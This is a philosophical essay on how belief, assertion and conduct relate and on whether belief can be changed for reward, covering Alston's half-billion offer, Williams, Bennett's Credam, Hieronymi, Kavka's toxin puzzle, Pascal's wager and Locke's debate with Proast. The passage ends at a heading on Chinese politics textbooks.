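# Belief, opinion and behaviour: what an agent believes, what it says and what it does

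## What belief, opinion, assertion and behaviour are

Belief is the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. Philosophers of mind treat it as one of the basic features of a mind, and psychologists and economists build theories on it. Other people cannot observe her beliefs directly. They have to infer them from what she says and what she does, and either can differ from what she believes.

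A guest at a country house looks at the morning sky and expects rain. Her host is anxious about the lunch he has planned on the lawn, so she tells him that the day will stay fine. Then she goes for a walk and takes an umbrella. She believes that it will rain but asserts that it will not, and taking the umbrella fits her belief. Speaking is behaviour too, so it helps to have a separate word, "conduct", for behaviour other than speech.

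### Belief

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. In ordinary English, "I believe that" often signals either doubt or a faith-like conviction, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. The philosophical sense implies neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as believing that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk.

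The guest believes a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "It will rain" and "Es wird regnen" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to it: the guest believes that it will rain, the host fears it and the gardener hopes for it. If it doesn't rain, the gardener is disappointed, but only the guest has made a mistake. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not for hopes or desires. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief should match the world, while a desire is not mistaken when the world doesn't match it.

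The guest need not be certain. Her credence, or degree of belief, is a number between 0 (certain that it will stay dry) and 1 (certain that it will rain). A bet is the usual way to give this number a meaning. If she thinks rain is three times as likely as not, her credence is 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. How credence relates to plain belief is unsettled. Someone with one ticket in a big, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may simply believe that her son is at school, with a much lower credence. If both reactions are reasonable, then belief is not just credence above some threshold.

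Halfway through her walk, the guest is thinking about lunch. She still believes that it will rain, but the belief is no longer "occurrent" (present to her mind). It is now a "standing" belief. Some beliefs may never have been occurrent. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than eleven, even if they have never thought about it.

Belief does not obviously require language either. An animal that goes behind a screen where there is food acts much like a person who believes the food is there. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that belief requires language, and so denied that animals and infants have beliefs, but most current theories of belief allow for believers that cannot speak.

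Acceptance is closely related to belief but is more a matter of choice. To accept a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. The guest could help lay the tables on the lawn and plan as if it were sure to be sunny, without believing that it will be. A person can also believe something without accepting it. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, describes someone who believes that a ladder is stable but will not take it for granted until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

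### Why belief needs desire

Believing that it will rain is not enough to make someone take an umbrella. The guest takes one because she also wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep the water off. Another guest who enjoyed getting wet could hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella in the hall. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped to define beliefs purely by outward behaviour, and the objection goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. Any accurate account of what a person who expects rain will do has to mention her desires and her other beliefs, which those philosophers wanted to replace with descriptions of behaviour.

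Functionalists, who characterise mental states by their typical causes and effects, put the rule in general terms. If a person believes that an action would bring about some result, wants that result and has no overriding contrary desire, she will typically form an intention to act. The guest's lie at breakfast follows this rule, as does her packing an umbrella. She wants a calm host, believes that a cheerful forecast will calm him and does not care enough about honesty to hold back. What she says conflicts with what she does, but her beliefs are consistent, because she has different purposes in speaking and in packing.

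Behaviour is therefore evidence about a combination of belief and desire, and seldom about belief alone. Suppose getting soaked would bother the guest ten times as much as carrying an umbrella. She then does better to carry one whenever her credence in rain is above 0.1. At a credence of 0.2 she would carry it and could still honestly tell her host that the day would probably stay fine, so the umbrella doesn't prove that she lied.

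Beliefs form and change more or less in response to evidence. The guest came to expect rain because she saw the clouds, and a clear sky at noon would normally change her mind. Desires don't respond to evidence in this way. This difference matters for rewards, because a reward can make an action more attractive without providing any evidence about the thing believed.

### Assertion, sincerity and Moore's paradox

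To assert something is to claim that it is true. Saying the words is not enough. A host who says "If it rains, we will eat in the hall" has not asserted that it will rain, and an actor who announces a storm on stage has not asserted that there is one.

An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. If the clouds pass over, the guest will have told her host something true, but she will still have been insincere. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, compared a lie to a promise made with no intention of keeping it. Both speakers do perform the act, whether asserting or promising, but they abuse it.

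Sincere and insincere assertions must share something, or lies would not work. One suggestion is that anyone who asserts something intends her hearer to think that she believes it. But people who stonewall, repeating a denial they know will convince nobody, are still asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces a more neutral formula to Max Black and to Davidson, on which a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. The guest does this at breakfast, although she never mentions her beliefs. "Represents" is hard to define here, because the actor also represents himself as believing in the storm, but without committing himself to anything.

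The best-known evidence that the formula is on to something comes from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is an absurd thing to say. Yet it does not seem to be a contradiction, since rain can fall on a person who fails to believe in it. "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is perfectly sensible, and so is "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it." If *p* stands for a proposition and B*p* for "I believe that *p*", the absurd sentence has the form

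*p* and not-B*p*.

There is a second form,

*p* and B(not-*p*),

and the guest would have produced an instance of it had she added her real view to her forecast: "The day will stay fine, but I believe that it will rain." If the clouds do pass, every word of that is true. She could not have said it and reassured anyone.

Littlejohn, in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion*, criticises Moore's own explanation, on which a speaker who asserts *p* implies, without stating it, that she believes *p*. If she then says that she doesn't believe it, she contradicts what she implied. The second form needs a further assumption, that asserting *p* also implies that one does not believe the opposite. Littlejohn thinks this inelegant, because there are other variants, such as "It is raining, but I don't know whether it is", and each may need its own assumption. He also objects that Moorean sentences are absurd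 to believe as well as to say. Someone who silently judged "It is raining and I don't believe it" would have asserted nothing, yet her judgement would still be absurd. "Nobody is speaking now", by contrast, defeats itself only when spoken aloud.

These objections weaken Moore's explanation more than they weaken the link between assertion and belief. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued that the fault lies in the thinker, who, on his assumptions, would have to believe both that she believed *p* and that she did not. Timothy Williamson proposed instead that assertion is subject to the norm that people should assert only what they know. Since most philosophers take knowledge to include belief, someone who presents herself as meeting this norm also presents herself as believing what she says. When the guest says "It will stay fine", her host is entitled, other things being equal, to conclude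 that she believes it, and her lie depends on that entitlement.

Opinion, in the sense that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the word, is a reflective commitment to the truth of a particular sentence.

### Four accounts of what a belief is

Philosophers agree on much of this but disagree about what sort of thing the guest's belief is. Representationalists, who are probably in the majority, think she has a representation in her head with the content that it will rain, stored in memory and available for inference and planning. Jerry Fodor thought these representations were sentences in an inborn "language of thought", while others think they are more like maps.

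Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of readiness to act, think and feel. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel lists some of the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge, such as the dispositions to say so in appropriate circumstances, to look there when one wants a beer and to be surprised to find none. McGinn, in *What is Belief?*, questions whether the belief is the disposition or the mental state that gives rise to it.

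Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that a good interpreter would explain by attributing that belief. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts what it will do. It is hard to predict from physics that a neighbour will board up her windows, stock up on food and make certain phone calls, but easy if one supposes that she expects a hurricane.

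A fourth account, a version of representationalism, explains belief in terms of information. Fred Dretske argued that an organism represents a condition when some part of the organism has the function of entering a certain state only if that condition holds. Beliefs, he argued, are an integrated set of such indicators, built up partly by learning and ready to guide action. Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a "map by which we steer" fits this view well.

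The guest is an easy case for all four accounts, which treat her in the same way. She has a motive for misleading her host, and she would no longer be ready to say "fine" if he left the room and her sister asked instead. A case is harder when someone speaks with no wish to deceive and then acts the other way. A representationalist can ask what is stored and how the person uses it. A dispositionalist may answer that the person is somewhere between believing and not believing, since she has only part of the pattern. Dennett and Davidson allow that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that no further fact then settles which is right.

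### Reward as incentive and as reinforcement

Suppose that the host, seeing the umbrella, offers his guest fifty pounds to leave it behind. She hears the offer, wants the money and puts the umbrella back. The offer is an incentive, a reward that an agent knows about and can act to obtain. It works through belief and desire, as already described. Her belief about the rain is unchanged, but she now also believes that leaving the umbrella will bring her fifty pounds, and she would rather have the money than stay dry.

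Now suppose that no one offers anything, but the guest comes every weekend and the host makes a delighted fuss of her whenever she forecasts sunshine. She never sets out to earn the fuss, but after some months she predicts fine weather more or less automatically. The reward has worked as reinforcement, meaning that it has changed her later behaviour by changing her, and it could do so whether or not she expected it.

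A single payment can be both an incentive and a reward, as wages often are, but either can occur without the other. The host's offer may get the umbrella back into the hall even if the host never honours it, so an incentive can work without anyone receiving a reward. A completely unexpected reward cannot have been anyone's reason for acting, but it may still make the action more frequent.

The distinction is easy to lose in reinforcement learning, in which engineers train artificial agents by reward. In slides on the subject, de Font Reaulx remarks that in the standard mathematical model the reward "teaches and is the target", meaning that it both drives the learning and defines what the agent should maximise. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this conflates two roles, since the reward that trains a system need not be what the system pursues.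 If engineers reward a robot for picking up trash, he says, the reward strengthens whatever internal routines led it to recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The robot may then go after trash without pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner's claim is about deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, and it should not be applied wholesale to people, who do sometimes work for the pay.

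The two kinds of reward may well differ in which of belief, opinion, assertion and conduct they can change. An incentive works on what the guest can choose to do. She can choose to leave an umbrella behind or to say something cheerful, but it is much less clear whether she could choose to expect sunshine, however much money she was offered. Reinforcement does not require a choice, so it might change states that no offer could. But the host's delight depends on what his guest says, regardless of whether she is right. Months of his delight might give her a habit of speech while she still privately expects rain, or might gradually change what she sees when she looks at the sky.

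## A large sum offered for believing something false

In 1988 the philosopher William Alston imagined someone offering money for a belief, rather than for an action like leaving an umbrella behind, which the host at the country house had offered to pay for. He asked his readers whether they could start believing at once, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a reason to try, he told them to suppose that someone would pay them $500,000,000 for believing it, and that they cared much more about the money than about believing the truth.

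Alston was sure that he could not make himself believe something false for a large sum of money, and he very much doubted that anyone could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) quotes the passage in which he introduces the example as "my argument for this, if it can be called that". He is really asking readers to try it themselves. His question is about direct control, the ability to form or drop a belief simply by deciding to. Most people have direct control over what they imagine, and can picture a pink elephant whenever they like. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that we can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal ever lived.

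Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people have direct control over at least some of their beliefs. Most philosophers now reject it. Some think that believing at will makes no sense for any agent, while others think that humans just happen to be unable to do it, as they are unable to blush at will. A minority of philosophers think that we lack this control only where the evidence is clear. Alston's example does not count against their view, because the evidence in it is very clear.

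### What the money can buy

Someone who wants the half-billion can say, even on television, that the United States is a colony. She can act as if it were one, by sending her taxes to London and refusing to vote for a president. She can also accept the claim as a premise and work out who would command the army and which court would hear her appeals. H. H. Price, in *The Freedom of Assent in Descartes and Hume*, from the Gifford Lectures, remarks that actors and hypocrites quite easily act on propositions they don't believe.

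The offer will change some of her beliefs too. She now believes that she could gain a fortune and that it would be very useful to think of the United States as a colony. She may decide to see a hypnotist, or to follow Pascal's advice to would-be Christians and live like a believer until belief comes. But if she heard on the news after a month of this that a royal governor had arrived in Washington, she would be astonished, while someone who believed what she has been saying would not.

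In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets aside two unmysterious ways in which an offer or a threat can produce belief. The first is by supplying evidence. If you think Bennett is incapable of threatening anybody, and he says he will kick you on both shins unless you believe otherwise, you may well change your mind, but only because his threat is evidence that you were wrong. Overhearing him threaten someone else would have shown you the same thing. The second is by getting you to undergo a procedure, such as hypnosis, that ends in belief. Bennett asks whether an inducement can produce a belief without supplying evidence and without getting the person to do something else first, in the way that "raise your arm and I'll make it worth your while" produces a raised arm.

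He thinks it can't, and that the same goes for desires. If he offers you a reward for raising your arm, you will want to raise it. If he offers you a reward for *wanting* to raise it, whether or not you raise it, he gives you a reason to wish you had the desire, which is different from having it.

Sharon Ryan, a defender of voluntarism, objects that the size of the reward proves little. A driver sees a mother and child walking by the road and freely decides not to hit them. She would not run them over even for a million dollars, yet nobody concludes that her driving is involuntary. But the driver refuses the money because she cares more about the two people, whereas Alston's reader would gladly take the money, has no scruple about believing something false, and still fails when she tries.

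Matthias Steup offers a related defence. He describes people who weigh the reasons for and against a proposition, decide what attitude to take towards it, and take that attitude because of their decision. A juror reaching a verdict might be an example. Steup argues that beliefs respond to evidence much as actions respond to practical reasons, and that counting only the second kind of response as freedom is mere prejudice. He may be right about freedom, but this doesn't help the person who wants the half-billion, because a belief that is free in this sense responds to evidence, and the offer is not evidence for the proposition.

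John Locke argued that it is pointless for a magistrate to punish dissenters for their religious beliefs. He reasoned that threats can secure obedience only in matters within people's power, and belief is not one of them. Bribing dissenters to change their beliefs would fail for the same reason.

### Williams's argument and the people of Credam

In "Deciding to Believe" (1970), Bernard Williams argued that no one could believe at will, because beliefs "aim at truth", and a state that did not purport to represent how things are would not be a belief. The inability to blush at will, by contrast, is just a fact about human psychology, and it is easy to imagine people who can do it.

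Harvard University's teaching handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) separates two arguments in Williams's discussion of believing at will. One concerns the time before I acquire the belief. If I could believe something at will, I could do so whether or not it was true, and with full awareness of what I was doing. But then, Williams suggests, I could hardly think of what I was about to acquire as a belief. Bennett sees no problem with thinking of it that way. I can tell myself that I will get myself to believe that *p*, that the belief will be false and I will be deluded, and that this is what I want. Someone who books a hypnotist to induce such a belief thinks something similar.

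Williams seems to have put more trust in his other argument, which is about what happens afterwards. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. If I can believe things at will, I must be able to know that I can.
2. To know that, I must be able to know of some particular belief, while I still hold it, that I acquired it at will.
3. If I acquired it at will, I acquired it regardless of whether it was true.
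4. But I cannot go on believing something while knowing that I acquired the belief, and still hold it, regardless of whether it is true.
5. So I cannot believe things at will.

Step 4 is the most plausible. If Alston's reader noticed that she believed the United States was a colony, and remembered that she believed it only because she had wanted the money, the belief would surely not last. Barbara Winters pointed out that someone might have the power to believe at will without knowing it, which would make step 1 false. Step 3 looks too strong for a person who can believe at will only when the evidence leaves the matter open. Step 2 resembles a bad argument about forgetting. I know that I forget things, although I can never know of a particular fact that I am forgetting it now. The handout includes a reply on Williams's behalf, that forgetting is not something we do, whereas knowing our own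 powers of action plausibly depends on knowing what we are doing when we use them.

Bennett invented a community called Credam to show that step 2 is false. Its people can acquire beliefs at will. They rarely do, because they rarely think "I don't believe this, but it would be good if I did". Occasionally someone with no talent for acting entertains the company by getting himself to believe something and behaving accordingly. The belief is always one for which he already saw some evidence. He wills himself to find it more likely to be true than false, and as soon as he succeeds he forgets that he willed anything.

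If a friend later tells a Credamite that he willed himself to hold a belief, he sometimes refuses to believe the friend, but usually he loses the belief and then remembers willing it. Every Credamite therefore knows from past cases that he can will himself to believe something, although he never holds a belief while remembering that he willed it. He satisfies steps 1 and 4 but not step 2.

Even the Credamites could not earn the money Alston offers. Bennett adds that they have tried paying volunteers to take on beliefs radically at odds with everything else they think, and the volunteers have always failed. To believe that the United States is a colony, a Credamite would have to forget the Revolutionary War, the Constitution and a long line of presidents, which is more than Credamites can forget.

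Bennett also objects that Williams's argument would rule out too much. Step 4 applies to any belief acquired without regard to truth, however slowly, so it should rule out using hypnosis to make oneself believe something. Williams thought that was possible, though objectionable. An explanation of why people can't believe at will has to account for why hypnosis might work when simply deciding to believe doesn't.

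Bennett tried to explain why we cannot believe things at will, but reported in print that he had failed. He proposed that a belief is a disposition, and that nothing can acquire a disposition without changing in some other way. Nobody can make a glass fragile without altering its structure, and perhaps nobody can acquire a belief without changing something else either. Five of his friends saw the same flaw in this argument. An arm cannot go up without moving at some particular speed and angle, yet we raise our arms at will.

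### Settling whether it is true

Pamela Hieronymi agreed with Bennett that Credam defeats Williams's argument but that Williams's conclusion was right. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on some question. If you are wondering whether the butler is innocent, his alibi bears on that question. If your life also depends on testifying convincingly that he is innocent, and you are a terrible liar, you have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent. But that reason bears on a different question, whether it would be good to believe it.

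On this account, to believe that *p* is to have settled the question whether *p*, which means you can fairly be asked what shows that *p* is true. Once you have settled the question, there is no further step of believing. Someone can decide to raise her arm and fail because it has gone numb, but nobody can be convinced that the butler is innocent and fail to believe it.

In the case of the half-billion dollars, Alston's reader finds the money a thoroughly convincing reason and forms an attitude in response to it. She comes to believe that it would be good to believe that the United States is a colony, or she intends to bring herself to believe it. To form the belief itself directly in response to the money, she would have to settle whether the United States is a colony on the basis of something she considers irrelevant to that question. Hieronymi concludes that this is impossible for any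 believer, however its mind works.

Hieronymi says that the Credamites, who seem to believe at will, instead *bring themselves* to believe, and differ from us only in that they can do it instantly. Whether something is voluntary depends on which question the person has to answer for. It does not depend on speed, since cooking dinner takes an hour and is as voluntary as raising an arm. A man standing in line to buy milk can explain every part of what he is doing by his reasons for wanting milk. A Credamite who wills himself to believe that it will be sunny can explain the willing by the advantages of a cheerful evening. But once he has the belief, he has to answer for whether it will be sunny, and those advantages have no bearing on that.

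Hieronymi's argument explains well why an offer of money can't convince someone in the way that evidence does, but it allows for a mind in which deciding to believe something reliably produces the belief. A Credamite who wanted a reward for believing that tomorrow will be sunny could decide to have the belief, have it a moment later and collect the reward. Hieronymi denies only that we should call this believing at will, and the person paying might not care what we call it.

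In *The Powers that Bind*, Levy and Mandelbaum (2014) argue that such minds are possible and that ours might come to resemble them. They point to a patient, apparently in a vegetative state, who answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining either playing tennis or walking around a familiar place. With enough practice, they suggest, someone like him might stop thinking about tennis and answer directly. Similarly, a person who found a quick and reliable way of changing how the evidence struck her might eventually change her belief without that intermediate step. Nobody currently knows such a method. Deciding to see the evidence differently is no easier than deciding to believe, since a view of the evidence is another belief, and to change it one would have to change one's view of what supports it.

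Nishi Shah's "How Truth Governs Belief" (2003) starts from the experience of making up one's mind. If I ask myself whether to believe that it is raining, I find myself asking whether it is raining, and only what bears on that seems relevant. Philosophers call this "transparency", because one looks through the question about belief to the question about the world. If I were deciding whether to *imagine* that it is raining, the fact that it would cheer me up would also be relevant. Shah explains transparency by arguing that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already holds it to the standard that it is correct only if true. Deliberating about what to believe means applying that standard, so the reward has no bearing on the answer.

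Hieronymi doubts that the explanation shows as much as Shah needs it to. Perhaps a Credamite could learn what belief is by watching how his neighbours make up their minds, without being disposed to deliberate as they do. Transparency would then hold for most believers, but not for everyone who understands what belief is.

This is also a fact only about deliberation, since people's wishes do affect what they believe. Levy and Mandelbaum describe a 1954 study in which Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth a film of a rough football game between their universities. On average, the Princeton students saw twice as many infractions by the Dartmouth players as the Dartmouth students did. But the students had not decided to see fouls, and presumably each would have said he was reporting what was on the screen. Likewise, if a frightening enough threat simply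 caused someone to believe what the threatener wanted, as Hieronymi allows it might, the belief would be something that happened to that person.

### The toxin puzzle

Belief may not be the only state of mind that is hard to produce by offering money. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined an eccentric billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning, whether or not you then drink the toxin. Kavka excluded hypnosis, as well as side bets that would make it costly not to drink.

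Many people would drink the toxin if the billionaire were paying them to drink it, since a million dollars easily makes up for a day's illness. But he is paying them to intend to drink it, which is much harder. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin can then only make you ill. It is hard to see how you could intend to drink it, knowing this. Kavka concluded that we cannot form intentions just because we would benefit from having them.

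Hieronymi reaches the same view by a different argument. To intend to do something is to have settled the question of whether to do it, and a reward for intending may have no bearing on that question. A government might think it useful to intend to retaliate, because the intention would deter an attack, and still see no reason to retaliate once deterrence had failed. It could give itself a reason, for instance by rigging its own bombs to explode at home unless launched. It would then be bringing about the intention indirectly, as someone might hire a hypnotist to bring about a belief.

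So belief's aim at truth cannot be the whole explanation, since intentions don't aim at truth. Belief and intention both settle a question, and an offer of money for believing or intending something need not help answer that question.

The parallel is imperfect because the person in Kavka's case can choose whether to drink. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, think a rational person could win the million by adopting the plan of drinking and then going through with it, because she does better with the whole plan than without it. Whether or not they are right, if she can become someone who goes through with her plans, her intention to drink will not be a mistake. Alston's reader can't make the belief correct in a similar way, because nothing the reader resolves to do will make the United States a colony.

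Offering money works much better when the believer can make the belief true. Richard Feldman notes that he can control whether he believes the lights in his office are off by switching them off. In an example from Rik Peels, Dr Transparent, a scientist who can read minds perfectly, promises you $10 if within a minute you come to believe that you will receive $10. Peels thinks that you can believe this at will, and partly for the money. Perhaps you can, but you know that the belief will be true if you hold it, so you are not being paid to ignore the evidence. If Dr Transparent instead offered you $10 to believe that the United States is a colony, you would face the same difficulty as in Alston's example.

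### Choosing when the evidence is close

William James, in "The Will to Believe" (1896), was interested in beliefs that help to make themselves true. A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will often behave in ways that make the acquaintance like him. If he waits for proof first, he may never get it. James accepted Alston's point decades before Alston made it, though he is usually remembered as a defender of believing what one wants. He wrote that we can *say* that Abraham Lincoln's existence is a myth, or that the two dollar bills in our pocket add up to a hundred dollars, but we are powerless to believe either.

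James's defence covers a narrower class of choices, which he called genuine options. Both possibilities must have some appeal for the person choosing, something important must be at stake, and the choice must be unavoidable. His main example was religion. If it is true, someone who waits for proof loses its benefits just as surely as someone who rejects it. James held that when the evidence cannot settle such a choice, our "passional nature" may rightly decide it. This is mainly a claim about what we are entitled to believe, but it would have no application if we had no choice about what we believe.

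In the fourteenth century, the English Dominican Robert Holcot reported that he could not settle an open question by a command of the will, and he thought that any honest person would find the same. It is also unclear whether James's chooser is forced to form a belief. She must either pray or not pray, but she can do either while regarding the question as undecided. This did not much trouble James, because he came close to identifying belief with a willingness to act. But anyone who thinks that a person can act wholeheartedly on a proposition she doesn't believe will say that his examples show people choosing how to live rather than what to believe.

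More recent voluntarists have looked for more ordinary examples. Carl Ginet describes a driver who is fifty miles from home when he starts to wonder whether he locked the front door. He half remembers doing it. He can go on worrying, or he can decide to believe that he locked it and enjoy the trip. Ginet gives similar accounts of a poker player who decides that her opponent is bluffing and a juror who decides that the defendant is guilty. In each case the evidence favours a conclusion without compelling it, and deciding to believe the conclusion consists in deciding to count on it.

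Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, makes the case more precisely. Suppose you are walking towards a road sign that is too far away to read. At first you should have no view about what it says, but from two feet away you should believe that it says "Exit 15". The evidence improves by tiny steps in between, so Roeber argues that at some point it must support believing and withholding judgement equally well. He thinks that in this "equipollent" case nothing stops you from doing either. Kurt Sylvan has denied that evidence is ever so evenly balanced. Roeber answers that this would make the chosen belief irrational but not impossible, since *thinking* that both attitudes are open to you may be enough to let you choose.

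Alston would say of examples like this that the driver has adopted a working assumption rather than acquired a belief. Levy and Mandelbaum suggest using surprise to tell the difference. They are responding to Keith Frankish, who holds that someone undecided about a proposition can come to believe it by adopting a policy of relying on it whenever she reasons about what is true. They argue that if she learned the proposition was false just after adopting the policy, she would be no more surprised than she would have been a minute earlier. A belief would have made her more surprised, so the policy has not produced one. The same test seems to count against the view that Ginet's driver has formed a belief. If his neighbour rang just after he made his decision and told him the door was standing open, he would probably say "I *knew* I should have gone back" rather than be very surprised.

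Levy and Mandelbaum take belief to come in degrees, and so does Bennett, who uses "believe" to mean "regard as highly likely". On this view, Roeber's walker has nothing to choose. If her credence that the sign says "Exit 15" is 0.8 when she starts to deliberate, and she learns nothing more, deciding will not raise it to 0.9. But if plain belief is more than a high credence, as the lottery example suggested, and partly consists in closing a question, she could keep a credence of 0.8 and still choose whether to close the question. The dispute over close cases is largely about what belief is, and more examples of such cases are unlikely to resolve it.

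Conor McHugh, who is not a voluntarist in the usual sense, thinks that considerations other than evidence can motivate a belief when the evidence permits but does not require it. So a small reward might get the walker to make up her mind a few steps sooner. If someone then asked why she believed that the sign said "Exit 15", she would presumably talk about the shapes of the letters. The money would have led her to stop looking, but she would have based her belief on what she had already seen.

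### What ordinary people think

Alston relied on readers trying the experiment on themselves, and Holcot and James also appealed to experience. A few psychologists and philosophers have tried to be more systematic. John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter (2018) gave people without philosophical training short stories about characters forming beliefs, and asked how far they agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Most agreed. The researchers took this as evidence that belief is voluntary and as a refutation of the idea that the concept of belief excludes choice.

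People use the word "choose" loosely. They say that they chose to get fit, though nobody gets fit just by deciding to. Nikolaj Nottelmann, Anthony Booth and Rune Lomholt (2023) found in their own studies that participants would describe a belief as chosen even when the character had plainly acquired it indirectly. Someone can therefore agree that people choose their beliefs and still deny that anyone has direct control over them.

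According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin's (2020) participants thought that other people could change their beliefs voluntarily more than they themselves could. One explanation is that we know our own evidence and feel how it constrains us, but see only other people's obstinacy. This fits Alston's experience better than it fits voluntarism. However, all these studies measure what people think about their control over belief. None gives participants a reason to believe something and then checks whether the belief has changed.

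### How much of the inability survives

The claim that believing at will is conceptually impossible holds only in Hieronymi's narrow form. People can't settle whether something is true on the basis of a consideration they think has no bearing on its truth. Williams made a stronger claim, but the example of Credam shows that he didn't establish it. There could be creatures that decide to have a belief and then have it, and an offer of money could lead them to do so.

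We do not seem able to believe something false for money, at least where the evidence is clear. The support for this is mostly introspective, which would be a serious weakness if people's introspective reports conflicted, but they agree on cases like the colony. James shared Alston's view of these cases, and defenders of voluntarism such as Ginet and Roeber use other kinds of examples. This is a claim about a psychological inability, and it is the claim that Alston's offer best supports.

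The case that people cannot believe something for money is much weaker when the evidence is closely balanced. Even then, I would not expect money to change a person's credence directly, but it might affect when she treats a question as closed, and some philosophers would call that a change in belief. Someone offering money could perhaps hurry her to a conclusion she was already close to drawing from evidence she already had, but that is far less than Alston's payer asked for.

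## Changing belief by roundabout means, from Pascal to school textbooks

More than three centuries before Alston made his offer, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal imagined a gambler in much the same position. The gambler comes to agree that believing in God would benefit him enormously, but he still doesn't believe. Pascal advised him to go to church anyway. This is indirect control, which means changing a belief by first changing something else, such as one's evidence, attention, habits or company.

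### Pascal's gambler

Pascal died in 1662, leaving the argument among his notes for a defence of Christianity. In W. F. Trotter's English version, Pascal (1910) compares the question of God's existence to a coin toss at an infinite distance, and says that reason cannot tell how the coin will land. Everyone has to bet all the same, because living without God is already a bet against him. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness. If not, the believer has only given up some pleasures. Let *p* be the gambler's credence that God exists and *c* the finite cost of a devout life. The expected value of believing is then

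*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c* = ∞,

however small *p* is, so long as it is above zero. The gambler therefore needs no evidence for God beyond what he already has. Denis Diderot objected that an imam could reason in the same way, and the wager does not settle which God to bet on.

The gambler accepts the reasoning, but tells Pascal that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for proofs and to work on his passions instead, by copying people who were once in his position. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. "Even this will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness," Pascal adds. "Deaden your acuteness" translates the French verb *abêtir*, to make someone like a beast. The gambler replies that this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

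The infinite prize gives the gambler a reason to go to mass, which he can do at will, but it does not make him believe. Any later belief must come from what happens to him there. Pascal hints that the routine might quiet the passions that have kept him from judging the question fairly, making him a better judge of it, or that it might dull his judgement. The two would look the same from outside, since in both cases a man goes to mass for a year and comes to believe.

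Williams objected that no one could keep a belief while knowing he had acquired it regardless of its truth. This objection has less force against roundabout methods than against believing at will. After a year, the gambler need not base his belief on the prize. If asked why he believes in God, he can cite sermons, prayers he thinks God answered, or the kindness of other churchgoers. These may be poor reasons, but they bear on whether God exists.

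Pascal's evidence doesn't show how often the remedy works, because he points to the people it cured and does not mention anyone who took holy water for years and stayed an unbeliever. William James also doubted that it would earn the infinite reward, and suggested that God might take particular pleasure in turning away people who had come to believe in this way.

### Penalties that make people listen

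Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that punishing dissenters cannot change their beliefs. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690. He agreed that force convinces nobody by itself, but said that people ignore good arguments out of laziness or prejudice and that a moderate penalty could get them to listen. Force would then help "indirectly and at a distance", while the arguments convinced them.

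Locke could not easily deny this. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he had written that once we have looked into a question, we cannot help assenting to what seems most probable, but that we can stop ourselves from looking. If looking is up to us, a fine can give us a reason to look.

In his later letters on toleration, Locke admitted that force might occasionally do some good in this way, but he attacked the scheme on other grounds. The law punished people for dissenting, whether or not they had considered the arguments. A Baptist might have thought about religion much harder than neighbours who went to the parish church out of habit and were not punished. The penalty also stopped as soon as the dissenter conformed, so the easiest way to escape it was to attend church without thinking about religion. A magistrate who wanted to reward consideration could not detect it, because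 he could see only who attended. Locke added that every ruler thinks his own religion is the true one, so Proast's rule would also let the King of France use force to make Protestants consider Catholicism.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in "Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution" (1988), concluded that Proast was right on the main point. Even if we can't choose our beliefs, we can choose what to read, whom to listen to and what to dwell on, and our beliefs depend on all of these. A government can ban heretics' books and require everyone to hear the orthodox preacher. Waldron thought that persecutors had usually known quite well what they could achieve this way.

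On this assessment, very little of Locke's original case survives. He was right that a penalty cannot replace an argument, but Proast had conceded that from the start. Waldron also complained that the case, even if it had succeeded, would have shown only that persecutors were wasting their time, not that they wronged anybody. A ruler content with outward conformity could have ignored it. Locke's practical replies hold up better. A penalty for not being seen in church gets people into church, but whether they consider anything there is largely up to them.

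### New politics textbooks in China

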